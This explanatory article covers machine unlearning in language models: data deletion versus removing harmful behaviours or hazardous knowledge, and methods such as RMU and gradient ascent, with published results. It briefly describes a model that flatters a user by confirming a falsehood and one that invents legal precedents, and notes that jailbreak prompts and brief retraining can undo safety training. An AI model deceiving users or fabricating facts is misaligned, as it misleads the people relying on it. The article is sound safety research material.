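# Unlearning harmful behaviours versus unlearning factual knowledge in language models

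## Background: how language models learn, and how they are trained to stop

Machine unlearning refers to methods that make a trained machine-learning model lose something it acquired in training. In work on large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers use the term for two different aims. One is to stop a model from responding in unwanted ways, such as being abusive, helping with a crime, or telling users a falsehood that pleases them. The other is to remove information or a skill, such as the text of a novel or the know-how for growing a pathogen. The same training methods often serve both aims, and a model that no longer answers questions on a subject can look much the same from outside whether or not it has lost the knowledge. Telling these two cases apart requires some understanding of how a model acquires its knowledge and its manner of speaking.

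### Learning by prediction

In the narrow technical sense, a language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the words "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the computer picks a word at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. With "all" in place, the leading candidate becomes "the", at 0.77. A chatbot's reply comes out of many such rounds. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

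Answering a question works the same way. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" it gives "Darwin" a high probability, because its training text contained many questions followed by their answers. The model computes these probabilities by applying fixed arithmetic to the input text and a very large set of adjustable numbers, rather than by looking up the author in a table. These numbers are called parameters, and most of them are also called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

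Training sets the weights. The training program runs the model on a passage of real text and compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The *loss* is a single number that measures the error. *Large Language Models* (Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2024) gives cross-entropy as the standard choice. For one token, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true continuation. If the passage above continued with "all", the loss is about 0.8; if it continued with "that", about 2.5. The program then computes the *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. It shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, by the gradient times a small constant called the learning rate. This makes the true token a little more likely in that context. A step in the opposite direction makes a chosen text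 less likely, and some unlearning methods do little more than this.

Training begins with a long phase called pretraining, which developers run on text gathered largely from the web. Jurafsky and Martin use unfinished sentences to show what a model can learn from this text. Completing "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" takes a fact about literature, and completing "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic. A model that repeatedly meets "The professor said that he" may also come to associate professors with men. The model learns all of this through the same procedure. If a forum post explains correctly how to pick a lock and insults the person who asked, every token counts towards the loss in the same way, so lowering the loss on that post means getting better at predicting both the instructions and the insult. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives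 Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trace both dangerous knowledge and toxic language in models to what they read in pretraining.

### Training towards preferred answers

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. It may well respond to a request with another request, since the web contains lists of them. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point to the limits of a model trained only to predict the next word. Developers therefore add a second phase, post-training.

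After pretraining, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model on them, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The model learns only from examples of good responses, and nothing in the data marks a response as bad.

Preference alignment trains a language model using comparisons between responses. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two or more responses to the same prompt they prefer. Developers use these judgements to train a separate network, the reward model, to score how well people would like a response to a given prompt. The language model then generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting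 too far from the starting model, because the language model can otherwise learn to produce odd text that the reward model happens to score highly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of human comparison but without a reward model. Each training item contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Training adjusts the weights so that the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF because it has no second network to train and the model does not have to generate new responses during training.

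The two techniques can be combined with others in one pipeline. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and code for every stage. After pretraining, the Olmo team applied supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks that include ones with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The DPO stage is relevant to unlearning because each training item pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, and some methods for unlearning harmful behaviour keep only the rejected response.

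### Deleting data from a trained model

The term "machine unlearning" originally had a narrower meaning. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) used it for reverting the effect of particular training data on a model. One motive was privacy. The highest court of the European Union had recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October 2014 Google had taken down 171,183 links under the ruling. Another was security, since attackers can slip bad examples into the training data of a malware detector. The third was convenience. A member of Cao and Yang's laboratory lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". News about the show kept arriving on the owner's phone even after the owner deleted the search record, because the deletion did not remove what the system had already inferred from it.

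The obvious way to make a model forget data is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. For one malware detector that Cao and Yang examined, this took more than a day. Their method took less than a second, but it required a learning algorithm that uses the training data only through a small number of sums. To remove an example, the method subtracts its contribution from those sums and recomputes the model.

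In a trained neural network, no single example has a separate contribution that can be subtracted from the weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Machine Unlearning*. Training is incremental, so the change that one example makes to the weights alters the gradient at every later step, and there is no efficient way to measure the example's overall effect. The paper nonetheless counts unlearning as successful only if training without the deleted data could have produced the resulting model.

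To meet that standard themselves, they made retraining faster. They split the training data into separate shards, trained one model on each, and combined the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. A deletion request then required retraining only the model whose shard held the data. On a simple dataset of shopping records, this method was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by more than 19 points, though starting from an already trained network recovered most of the lost accuracy. The trend is discouraging for language models, which are larger still and which developers typically train as one network.

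Retraining a language model can cost millions of dollars. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the Olmo 3 model with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, which they price at $2.75 million. Pretraining, which a developer would have to repeat to remove a web page, took roughly 47 of those days. They quote $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, a larger Chinese model. For Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, the research group Epoch AI estimates $490 million and 246 million chip-hours. That is about 180 times the cost of Olmo 3, though the estimate carries considerable uncertainty because xAI's public statements are vague. No developer will spend that much on one person's request, and developers receive many requests.

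Retraining a model without certain data is expensive, and it also requires finding that data. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, consider a rights-holder who wants a model to stop reproducing a song. The rights-holder can't know which documents, quotations and near-copies, among trillions of tokens, let the model recite it.

### Forget set and retain set

Researchers mostly modify a finished large language model rather than retrain it. The usual method uses a *forget set*, which contains the examples to train against, and a *retain set*, which contains examples on which the model should perform as before. In the original, data-deletion sense, the forget set is the training data that the developer must delete, and the retain set is the rest of the training data.

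In practice, the forget and retain sets are often much looser than that. Atil and colleagues, for example, used Wikipedia articles as their retain set. Their forget set was biosecurity and cybersecurity text to remove dangerous knowledge, and a collection of toxic sentences to remove toxicity. The toxic sentences are samples of a kind of language rather than documents whose traces someone wants erased, and the method is the same whether or not the model ever read them.

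A method that only lowers the probability of text in the forget set can badly damage the model's general abilities, because the weights that make a harmful sentence likely also help to make ordinary sentences likely. The retain set is there to limit this damage. In the common set-up described in *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), training minimises the sum of two losses. One falls as the model moves away from the forget set, and the other rises if the model gets worse on the retain set or departs from its old predictions there. A coefficient sets the weight of the second loss. If it is too low, the model degrades, and if it is too high, the model unlearns little.

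### How the word widened

Once researchers had tools for pushing a model away from a set of examples, they began to use them for more than deletion requests. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), lets readers follow this change year by year. In 2022, Jang and colleagues used gradient ascent to target private information, which was still close to the original purpose, while Lu and colleagues trained a model away from toxic and repetitive text. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a model forget Harry Potter. They wanted it to stop producing Harry Potter content from any source, including the novels, blog posts and news articles, so their target was a subject rather than a list of documents. Yao and colleagues targeted responses to harmful prompts that same year. In 2024, Li and colleagues released WMDP, a set of test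 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the aim became to lower a model's score on them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a glossary of terms for attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The January edition (NIST, 2024) described machine unlearning as a technique that lets users have their own records removed from a model. NIST's 2025 entry for *machine unlearning* keeps that use and adds a second, the removal of "unwanted capabilities or knowledge".

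Not everyone accepts this broader use of "unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for deletion of a precisely specified forget set, judged against a model retrained without it, and to call the rest by other names such as suppression, editing or refusal. They object mainly to how unlearning is tested. Many benchmarks count a model as having forgotten when it fails to give the reference answer, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, even though a model that had never seen the data might still guess some answers partly right. Atil and colleagues keep the broad word but argue that it covers a family of problems that need different methods. The broad usage has stuck. Jha and colleagues, for example, describe unlearning as the removal of data, knowledge or behaviours, though they note that most methods and benchmarks still assume data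 deletion. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "unlearned" alone what the developer wanted to remove.

Yoon and colleagues give the example of a request for help making a bomb. A developer may want a model that *will not* give the instructions, however the user words the request. Such a model can keep all its chemistry knowledge, and should still explain to a student why some compounds are unstable. Or the developer may want a model that *could not* give the instructions, because it no longer has the knowledge needed to write them. This is a stronger protection, but it is harder to decide how much to remove, since much of the relevant chemistry has ordinary uses. The reason to attempt it is that adversarial prompts can get round refusal training, as *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark paper, notes. *ConceptGuard* adds that unlearning aims to remove the capability itself, but that current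 methods may only hide it. A user who makes the plain request and gets no instructions can't tell which kind of model replied.

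## What a model does and what it knows: telling the two targets apart

Before training starts, a developer has to decide whether the model should withhold something or no longer know it. The choice affects what goes into the forget set and what counts as success.

A *behaviour target* is something the model should stop saying or doing, in all contexts or in some, such as insulting users. A *knowledge target* is information or skill the model should no longer have, however anyone asks for it, such as the ability to help someone culture a dangerous virus. The definition includes skills because much of what a model can do, such as writing working code, doesn't reduce to a list of facts. A tester can check for insults by looking at the model's replies in the situations where insults are unwanted, but to check for knowledge about the virus, the tester has to try every route to it, including rewordings,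 multiple-choice questions and other languages.

Both definitions specify the aim but not the method, so a developer can try to remove knowledge and end up training a behaviour. In an example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, Ishibashi and Shimodaira (2023) tried to unlearn the knowledge in a set of questions and answers by fine-tuning the model to give replies such as "I don't know". This changes the model's behaviour, but may or may not remove the answers.

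Liu and colleagues divide unlearning differently, distinguishing between removing the influence of particular data, which they connect with intellectual property, and removing a capability, which they think is more practical for safety. Removing abusive replies and removing weapons know-how both count as removing a capability, so a developer needs another criterion to tell them apart.

### Two tests

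One useful test is whether a legitimate use needs the same information as a harmful one. If a chemistry teacher needs information that a bomb-maker also needs, removing it makes the model less useful to the teacher.

The other question, the withholding test, is whether the developer would be satisfied if the model still had the information but never gave it in this way. The aim is a behaviour target if so and a knowledge target if not.

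The withholding test classifies the aim, and the shared-use test gives an idea of how much removal would harm legitimate uses. An aim is difficult when the developer can't accept a model that merely withholds the information and other people have good reasons to want it.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model calls a user an idiot while helping with a job application. The developer would be content with a model that knew abusive words but never used them against a user, so this is a behaviour target. The model also needs those words to help moderators sort hostile comments, novelists write quarrels, and language learners understand slurs. Removing the knowledge could even work against the target, because a model that can't recognise a word as abusive is less likely to avoid it.

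Lying is an even clearer case. A user writes that the capital of Australia must be Sydney and asks for confirmation. The model agrees, although it answers "Canberra" whenever someone asks the question neutrally. Users need the correct answer, which the model had but didn't give. Unlearning "Canberra" would turn the lie into a mistake and leave the user just as misinformed. The model should also keep its knowledge that people often guess Sydney, and its understanding of lying, which it needs when a user asks whether an email is a scam.

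Inventing facts is also a behaviour target, though it can look like a problem of knowledge. For example, a model asked for a legal precedent may cite a court case that never took place. Liu and colleagues list reducing such hallucinations among the aims of earlier unlearning work, but there is often no stored false case to remove. In such cases, the model produces a plausible name because it has no real one to offer. That skill is useful to anyone preparing a mock trial, so a developer would accept a model that kept it but never presented an invented case as a real precedent.

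Some falsehoods come from the training text, such as the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. The withholding test gives the same result for these. A model has to know the myth to correct someone who believes it, and the developer only wants the model to stop asserting the myth as true.

A request to unlearn song lyrics may concern what the model does or what it knows. *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024), a paper on unlearning memorised text, targets exact passages, for reasons that include privacy and copyright. Few legitimate uses need a whole lyric word for word, though many need related information, such as who wrote the song or what it is about. Removing the exact words would therefore do little harm, provided the related information stayed. The withholding test depends on what the rights-holder objects to. If the objection is that a chatbot gives users free copies,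 a model that stores the lyric but never recites it is good enough, and so is a filter that checks replies against the text. If the objection is that the weights contain a copy at all, the lyric must be removed from them. "Make the model stop reproducing my song" could mean either, so the developer should find out which before choosing a method.

Bomb instructions are the hardest of these cases, partly because of the form of the training data. A *harmful pair* is a prompt and a harmful response to it, used as one item of a forget set. If the prompt asks how to build a bomb and the response explains how, the pair contains both conduct (going along with a person who wants to hurt people) and a procedure (the materials, quantities and order of the steps). The whole response is treated as harmful, and nothing in the pair marks whether the developer objects to the conduct or the procedure.

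Whether it is enough for a model to withhold an answer depends on whom the developer is worried about. Refusal may not stop someone who uses a jailbreak prompt, a harmful request reworded so that a model trained to refuse it answers anyway. A developer worried about that person has to target the knowledge itself, and the shared-use test then becomes a serious problem because the chemistry also has ordinary uses.

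Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, faced the same problem with biological and digital weapons. They sorted knowledge by hazard, from general biology at the safe end to bioweapon recipes at the dangerous end. Between these are precursors such as expert-level virology and techniques for reconstructing viruses. They aimed to remove the precursors, to make the most dangerous knowledge harder to reach, while keeping as much of the safe knowledge as they could. For chemistry, they only measured hazardous knowledge, because they doubted that the benefit of unlearning it would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

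They also noted that removing security knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggested giving the public the unlearned model and giving the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. This avoids the conflict between the two tests, but the provider has to check who its customers are and what they intend, and the arrangement can't work once the original model's weights are public.

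### Conduct unwanted everywhere, and conduct unwanted in some contexts

Some behaviour is wrong in any conversation. For example, it is hard to think of a setting in which a model should sincerely assure a user that a dangerous dose is safe. Whether other behaviour is wrong depends on the setting. Insults are a fault in a reply to a customer but may be exactly right in a scene from a play. An explanation of how to pick a lock is appropriate for a hobbyist but not for someone who has just mentioned that a neighbour is away on holiday.

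This affects the data a developer needs. A list of bad responses describes the target well enough only when those responses are bad in every context. When a response is bad only in some contexts, it belongs in the forget set under one prompt and in the retain set under another, and a list of bad responses would teach the model to avoid it under both. A developer who wants the model to keep giving the response in a play, for example, has to put some plays in the retain set. Liu and colleagues call the set of cases that should change the unlearning scope, and criticize earlier work for often leaving its boundary undefined.

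Forget sets of toxic text often lack context. Atil and colleagues used toxic sentences from ParaDetox, a collection for research on rewriting such sentences politely, and these have no surrounding conversation. Training against them treats the language as unwanted wherever it occurs, including in a comment that a moderator pastes in for assessment.

### How RMU unlearns hazardous knowledge

The definitions and tests so far concern what a developer wants. Atil and colleagues investigated whether behaviour and knowledge also differ inside the model. They applied a method designed for knowledge to toxic language and compared it with a method designed for toxicity.

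The knowledge method is derived from Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions to be close to dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%.

A language model processes text in a few dozen successive rounds of arithmetic, called layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called the token's representation, which later layers use to predict what comes next. Gradient ascent and most other unlearning methods work on the model's final probabilities, whereas RMU works on the representations at one layer partway through the model.

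The developer keeps two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training. Before training begins, the program draws a random vector u of length 1 and keeps it fixed. It then repeats the following steps.

1. Run a passage from the forget set, such as a virology paper, through the model in training, and read each token's representation at the chosen layer.
2. Measure the squared distance between that representation and c·u, where c is a number that sets how long the target vector is. The average over all tokens is the forget loss.
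3. Run a passage from the retain set through both copies, and measure the squared distance between their representations of each token. The average is the retain loss.
4. Change the weights slightly so that the total falls.

In symbols, with h(t) for a token's representation in the model in training and h₀(t) for the same token in the frozen copy:

```
forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²
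retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²
total loss  = forget loss + α × retain loss
```

Suppose each representation had only two numbers, u were (0.6, 0.8) and c were 10. The target would be (6, 8). A token from the virology paper with the representation (1, 2) would contribute 5² + 6² = 61 to the forget loss. Training would push the representation of every token in the paper towards (6, 8), whatever the token meant. An ordinary token whose representation had drifted from (3, 1) to (3.5, 1) would contribute 0.25 to the retain loss, which is scaled by the balancing coefficient α.

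Later layers then receive much the same meaningless vector for every token of hazardous text. Li and colleagues think the vector's unusual length makes it hard for those layers to process. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue mathematically that the push lowers the model's confidence in any next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that the forget loss fails to converge where representations are already longer than c, which makes RMU less effective in the middle and later layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, adjusts c to the length of the representations.

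RMU did well at its intended purpose. On Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, it cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But the model's knowledge of two subjects close to the target, introductory virology and computer security, dropped sharply. RMU is still a standard comparison, but later methods do better. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, introduces a method that leaves less of the hazardous knowledge in Llama 3 8B and Yi 34B than RMU does, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

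### What happened when the target was toxic language

Atil and colleagues worked with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3. For hazardous knowledge, they altered RMU by replacing its distances with angles, so that the loss depends only on a representation's direction, not its length. They also used reinforcement learning to adjust α during training, because the best value varied widely between models.

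Reusing the knowledge objective on toxic text reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. The researchers then built another objective based on *probes*. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates a property of a text from the model's representation of it, in this case whether the text is toxic. Training a probe yields a direction in the space of representations, and the further a representation lies along that direction, the higher the probe's toxicity estimate. The researchers trained separate probes at different layers of the unmodified model, using the representation of the last token in each text. Most pairs of layers had rather different toxicity directions, with cosine similarities below 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

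The new forget loss measures how far a toxic sentence's last-token representation lies along the toxicity direction at each chosen layer, then sums the squares. The loss is zero when the representation has no component along any of these directions. In the main experiments, applying the loss at nine layers (three early, three middle and three late) cut toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model. In further tests on Llama, changing one or two layers did almost nothing, groups of three or more worked better on average, and the choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number.

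Each result gets a single score, which is success at unlearning multiplied by retained general knowledge. Retained knowledge is measured by MMLU accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. A model with a toxicity of 0.3 and an MMLU accuracy of 62.5% would get 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Because a model has a score even before unlearning, the change in score measures the effect of unlearning.

| Model | Knowledge: original | Knowledge: RMU | Knowledge: new objective | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: new objective |
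|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The toxicity objective beat RMU on all four models, which supports the argument, but the gains over the original models were small. Llama improved by 0.09 and the others by 0.02 or 0.03.

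The knowledge results are more of a problem. The new knowledge objective's score of 0.00 on Llama almost certainly means that the model's MMLU accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, because the unlearning part of the score could reach zero only if the model answered every hazardous question correctly. The objective therefore badly damaged one of the four models. Adaptive RMU also scored 0.00, on Mistral. Standard RMU barely changed the knowledge score on Llama, Qwen or Olmo, so its failure on toxic language in those three models is hardly evidence about toxicity. RMU clearly worked for knowledge and failed for toxicity only on Mistral.

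Poor tuning could explain some of this. In the toxicity experiments, the learned value of α ended at 78 for Mistral and 0.41 for Olmo, an almost two hundredfold difference, so any fixed setting is likely to be badly wrong for some model. In *Split, Unlearn, Merge*, Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) got no satisfactory results from RMU on Llama 2, which they attributed to the difficulty of tuning it. On Zephyr, with Li and colleagues' original settings, RMU cut the share of toxic completions from 20.48% to 14.61%, with no loss on general benchmarks. The forget set and the test prompts came from the same dataset of hate speech, which made the test easier, but a drop of more than a quarter is still hard to reconcile with the view that a knowledge objective can't reduce toxicity. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracting the resulting change from the original weights worked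 much better, reducing the share to 5.65%.

The comparison in Atil and colleagues' paper also favours the toxicity objective. Its probes were trained on TRuST, a set of texts with human toxicity labels, and a classifier from the same project graded the final outputs. RMU had no access to those labels. The two objectives also differ in other ways, including the number of layers, the choice of tokens, and whether the direction is random or learned. Atil and colleagues didn't test whether learned directions at several layers help less with hazardous knowledge, so their results don't show that toxicity needs its own kind of objective. In the context of hazardous knowledge, *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU-style methods for disturbing representations without regard to the features in them, so informed directions may be better for both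 targets.

Atil and colleagues also ran no *relearning test*, in which a researcher trains the unlearned model a little further and measures how fast the target returns. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) ran one on smaller models in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. Their method trains the model on a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same prompt, and makes its representations of the two hard to tell apart. They scored outputs with an automated service that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. The original Gemma 2B model scored 0.486. RMU lowered the score to 0.356, but further training on ten toxic examples raised it to 0.579, higher than before unlearning. Their method lowered the score to 0.215, and the same ten examples raised it only to 0.257. DPO lowered it to 0.244, and the examples raised it to 0.304.

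Together, the three papers suggest that RMU can reduce toxic output somewhat when the settings suit the model, and that methods that use information about what makes text toxic usually reduce it further. One plausible reason for RMU's limited effect is that toxic sentences consist mostly of ordinary words, so pushing the representations of all of them towards a random vector conflicts with the retain set. A virology paper, by contrast, is full of unusual terms, and RMU can scramble the model's representations of those without affecting much else. None of the three papers tests this explanation.

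Stopping toxic replies is a behaviour target, but the objectives of Atil and of Sepahvand both work by weakening the model's internal distinction between toxic and harmless text. A moderator's assistant needs that information. Both teams checked general ability with MMLU, which doesn't test whether a model can recognise abuse. Either method could therefore have removed knowledge that should be kept under the shared-use test, and the published scores would not show the loss.

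### What post-training moves and what it leaves in place

Atil and colleagues support their case by citing Du, Li and colleagues (2025) on how post-training changes a model internally. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compares pretrained models with their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families.

To find where a model handles a fact, researchers in one study used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the true statement and recorded its representations. Then they ran it on the false one, replaced a single representation with the corresponding one from the true statement, and checked whether the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true". They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the substitution affected the answer. In the Llama family, the maps for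 the pretrained and fully post-trained models were nearly identical, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements.

Although the locations stayed fixed, Du and colleagues conclude that post-training adds new representations of facts while keeping the old ones usable. Representations copied from the pretrained model into the post-trained one almost always worked, while copying in the other direction often failed.

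Refusal behaved differently. They found a refusal direction by subtracting the model's average representation of harmless requests from its average representation of harmful ones. The post-trained Llama refused 98% of harmful test requests. It refused only 1% after they removed its own refusal direction from its representations, but still refused 95% when they removed the pretrained model's direction instead. So the post-trained model relies on something different to refuse than the pretrained model does.

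Atil and colleagues take this as a sign that safety behaviours are less firmly anchored than facts. That seems right for refusal, but developers install refusal during post-training, so post-training can be expected to change it. Models learn toxic language in pretraining, as they do facts, and Atil and colleagues cite evidence that the internal features promoting toxic words largely survive DPO. In this respect toxic language looks more like factual knowledge than like refusal, and "behaviour" may be too broad a category to have a single mechanism.

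Du and colleagues' work is more directly relevant to the model that lies about Canberra. They also looked for a direction separating true statements from false ones, and found that it hardly changed in post-training. When they applied a probe trained on the pretrained Llama to the post-trained model's representations, its accuracy was within four percentage points of a probe trained on the post-trained model itself, on all six test sets. They used plain factual statements and didn't study models that were lying. But if the same holds when a model tells a user what the user wants to hear, the model still represents the claim as false while asserting it. A developer can then try to change the assertion without removing the fact.

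## How training on harmful prompt-response pairs works

The most direct way to change what a model says is to collect bad responses and train the model to make them less likely. This is *negative-only training*, in which the data marks responses as wrong and includes no right ones. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023; revised for NeurIPS 2024) developed it into a general method for harmful responses. Its results are mainly of historical interest because the models tested are small and old by now, but later papers still build on its loss functions or use its method as a baseline.

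### Where the pairs come from

Yao and colleagues suggest collecting the harmful pairs in the forget set from user complaints and from red teaming, in which a developer's staff or software tries to provoke bad responses. Red teaming is easy to automate because a model without safety training readily gives bad responses. Good responses cost more, since developers often have to pay people to write them. In their experiments, Yao and colleagues used harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset for preference alignment.

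Like the toxic sentences in Atil and colleagues' forget set, the pairs don't have to be in the model's training data, because they are examples of a kind of behaviour. The responses don't have to be written by the model either. A developer who finds a response explaining how to shoplift wants the model to stop helping with theft in general, including when it is asked new questions.

The usual test for data deletion compares the model with one retrained without the data. This test doesn't work if the harmful pairs were never in the training data, because the retrained model would be as harmful as the original. Yao and colleagues instead aim for responses to the harmful prompts that are very different from those in the forget set, and for this effect to carry over to similar prompts. Responses to ordinary prompts should stay close to the original model's, and the procedure should take little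 compute.

### The three losses

For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is the ordinary next-token loss, added up over the response:

```
L(x, y) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)
```

The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens. Yao and colleagues found that unlearning worked much better this way than when they also trained on the prompt.

The method combines three losses. Here x_f and y_f are a harmful prompt and its response, y_r is a random response to some other question, and θ stands for the weights:

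```
forget loss   = − Σ L(x_f, y_f)                     (all harmful pairs)
mismatch loss =   Σ average over y_r of L(x_f, y_r) (all harmful prompts)
normal loss   =   Σ KL(p_original ‖ p_current)      (all tokens of normal responses)

θ  ←  θ − ε₁·∇(forget loss) − ε₂·∇(mismatch loss) − ε₃·∇(normal loss)
```

The symbol ∇ means the gradient, and the three ε are weights that the developer chooses.

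The forget loss is the negative of the model's prediction error on the harmful response, so lowering the loss raises the error. This is *gradient ascent* (GA), the reverse of ordinary training.

The mismatch loss trains the model to answer a harmful prompt with a random response from the normal dataset, so a question about poisoning someone might get an answer about the calendar. Yao and colleagues point out that a model can stop giving harmful responses by losing either the harmful content or the ability to write coherent text. The random responses are at least grammatical, so training on them should make the loss of coherence less likely.

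They also argue that the mismatch loss helps when the model is almost certain of the harmful response, which makes the gradient on that response small. The effect of a GA step is roughly proportional to the square of the gradient's length, so a small gradient has very little effect. Including the gradient for a random response adds to the effect if it points the opposite way. This argument is rather weak, because the extra effect also shrinks with the harmful response's gradient, though more slowly, and the random response's gradient is not guaranteed to point the opposite way.

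The normal loss uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It multiplies each possible next token's original probability by the logarithm of the ratio of its original to its current probability, then adds up the results. A token whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01 contributes 0.5 × log 50, or about 2, while one that falls by the same factor from 0.001 to 0.00002 contributes only about 0.004. The loss therefore mainly protects continuations to which the original model assigned high probability.

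Yao and colleagues included it because GA alone ruined the model. After about 1,000 batches, Meta's OPT-1.3B, which has 1.3 billion parameters, responded with nonsense to ordinary questions as well as harmful ones. When asked which language all Europeans speak, it repeated the word "Answer" between rows of hash signs. Ordinary training on normal questions and answers didn't prevent this damage well enough, and matching the original model's probabilities worked best. The normal questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions. It has the same question-and-answer format as the harmful pairs, which makes it harder for the model to tell the two sets apart by format.

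The training runs were short, at 1,000 batches of one or two harmful pairs each. The best weights varied a lot across models and versions of the method, with ε₁ ranging from 0.05 to 2.

### What the models did afterwards

Yao and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B on 200 harmful prompts from the forget set and 200 that the models had not seen during unlearning. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on ordinary book text. The table gives the share of responses that a classifier judged harmful, first for prompts in the forget set and then for unseen ones. Both GA columns include the normal loss.

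| Model | Original | Trained on books | GA | GA with mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 47% / 53% | 34.5% / 34.5% | 1% / 3% | 6% / 7% |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% / 52.5% | 15% / 16% | 1.5% / 4% | 3% / 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 54% / 51.5% | 51% / 52.5% | 2% / 1% | 1% / 3% |

The drop is large and carries over to unseen prompts, although these came from the same dataset. The classifier was also trained on that dataset, which Yao and colleagues see as a reason to trust it, but this means the whole test relies on a single dataset.

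Most of the responses were blank or nonsensical, so the low rates don't mean that the models had learned to refuse. To "Who can I steal money from?", OPT-1.3B gave only whitespace after GA. With the mismatch loss, it remarked on the size of the solar system. The NeurIPS version prints the whitespace response as "I can't assist it", because the researchers ran the outputs through a program that detects gibberish and replaces it with that sentence. A reader who misses the note explaining this could easily mistake the response for a refusal by the model.

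Yao and colleagues regard nonsense as the best possible result when the data contains no good response. For developers who want refusals, Yao and colleagues suggest training on "I can't assist it" instead of the random responses. On OPT-1.3B, this gave harmful rates of 1% and 3%, with readable text. However, this version is no longer negative-only, because the training data contains an example of a right response.

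The mismatch loss didn't reliably keep the text coherent. One measure is the share of distinct tokens in a response, which is close to zero when a model repeats one character. On OPT-1.3B this share was 0.118 after GA and 0.832 with the mismatch loss, but on Llama 2 it was 0.953 after GA and only 0.240 with the mismatch loss. For OPT-1.3B, the researchers also used a learning rate ten times lower for the version with the mismatch loss, and this may be what preserved the text.

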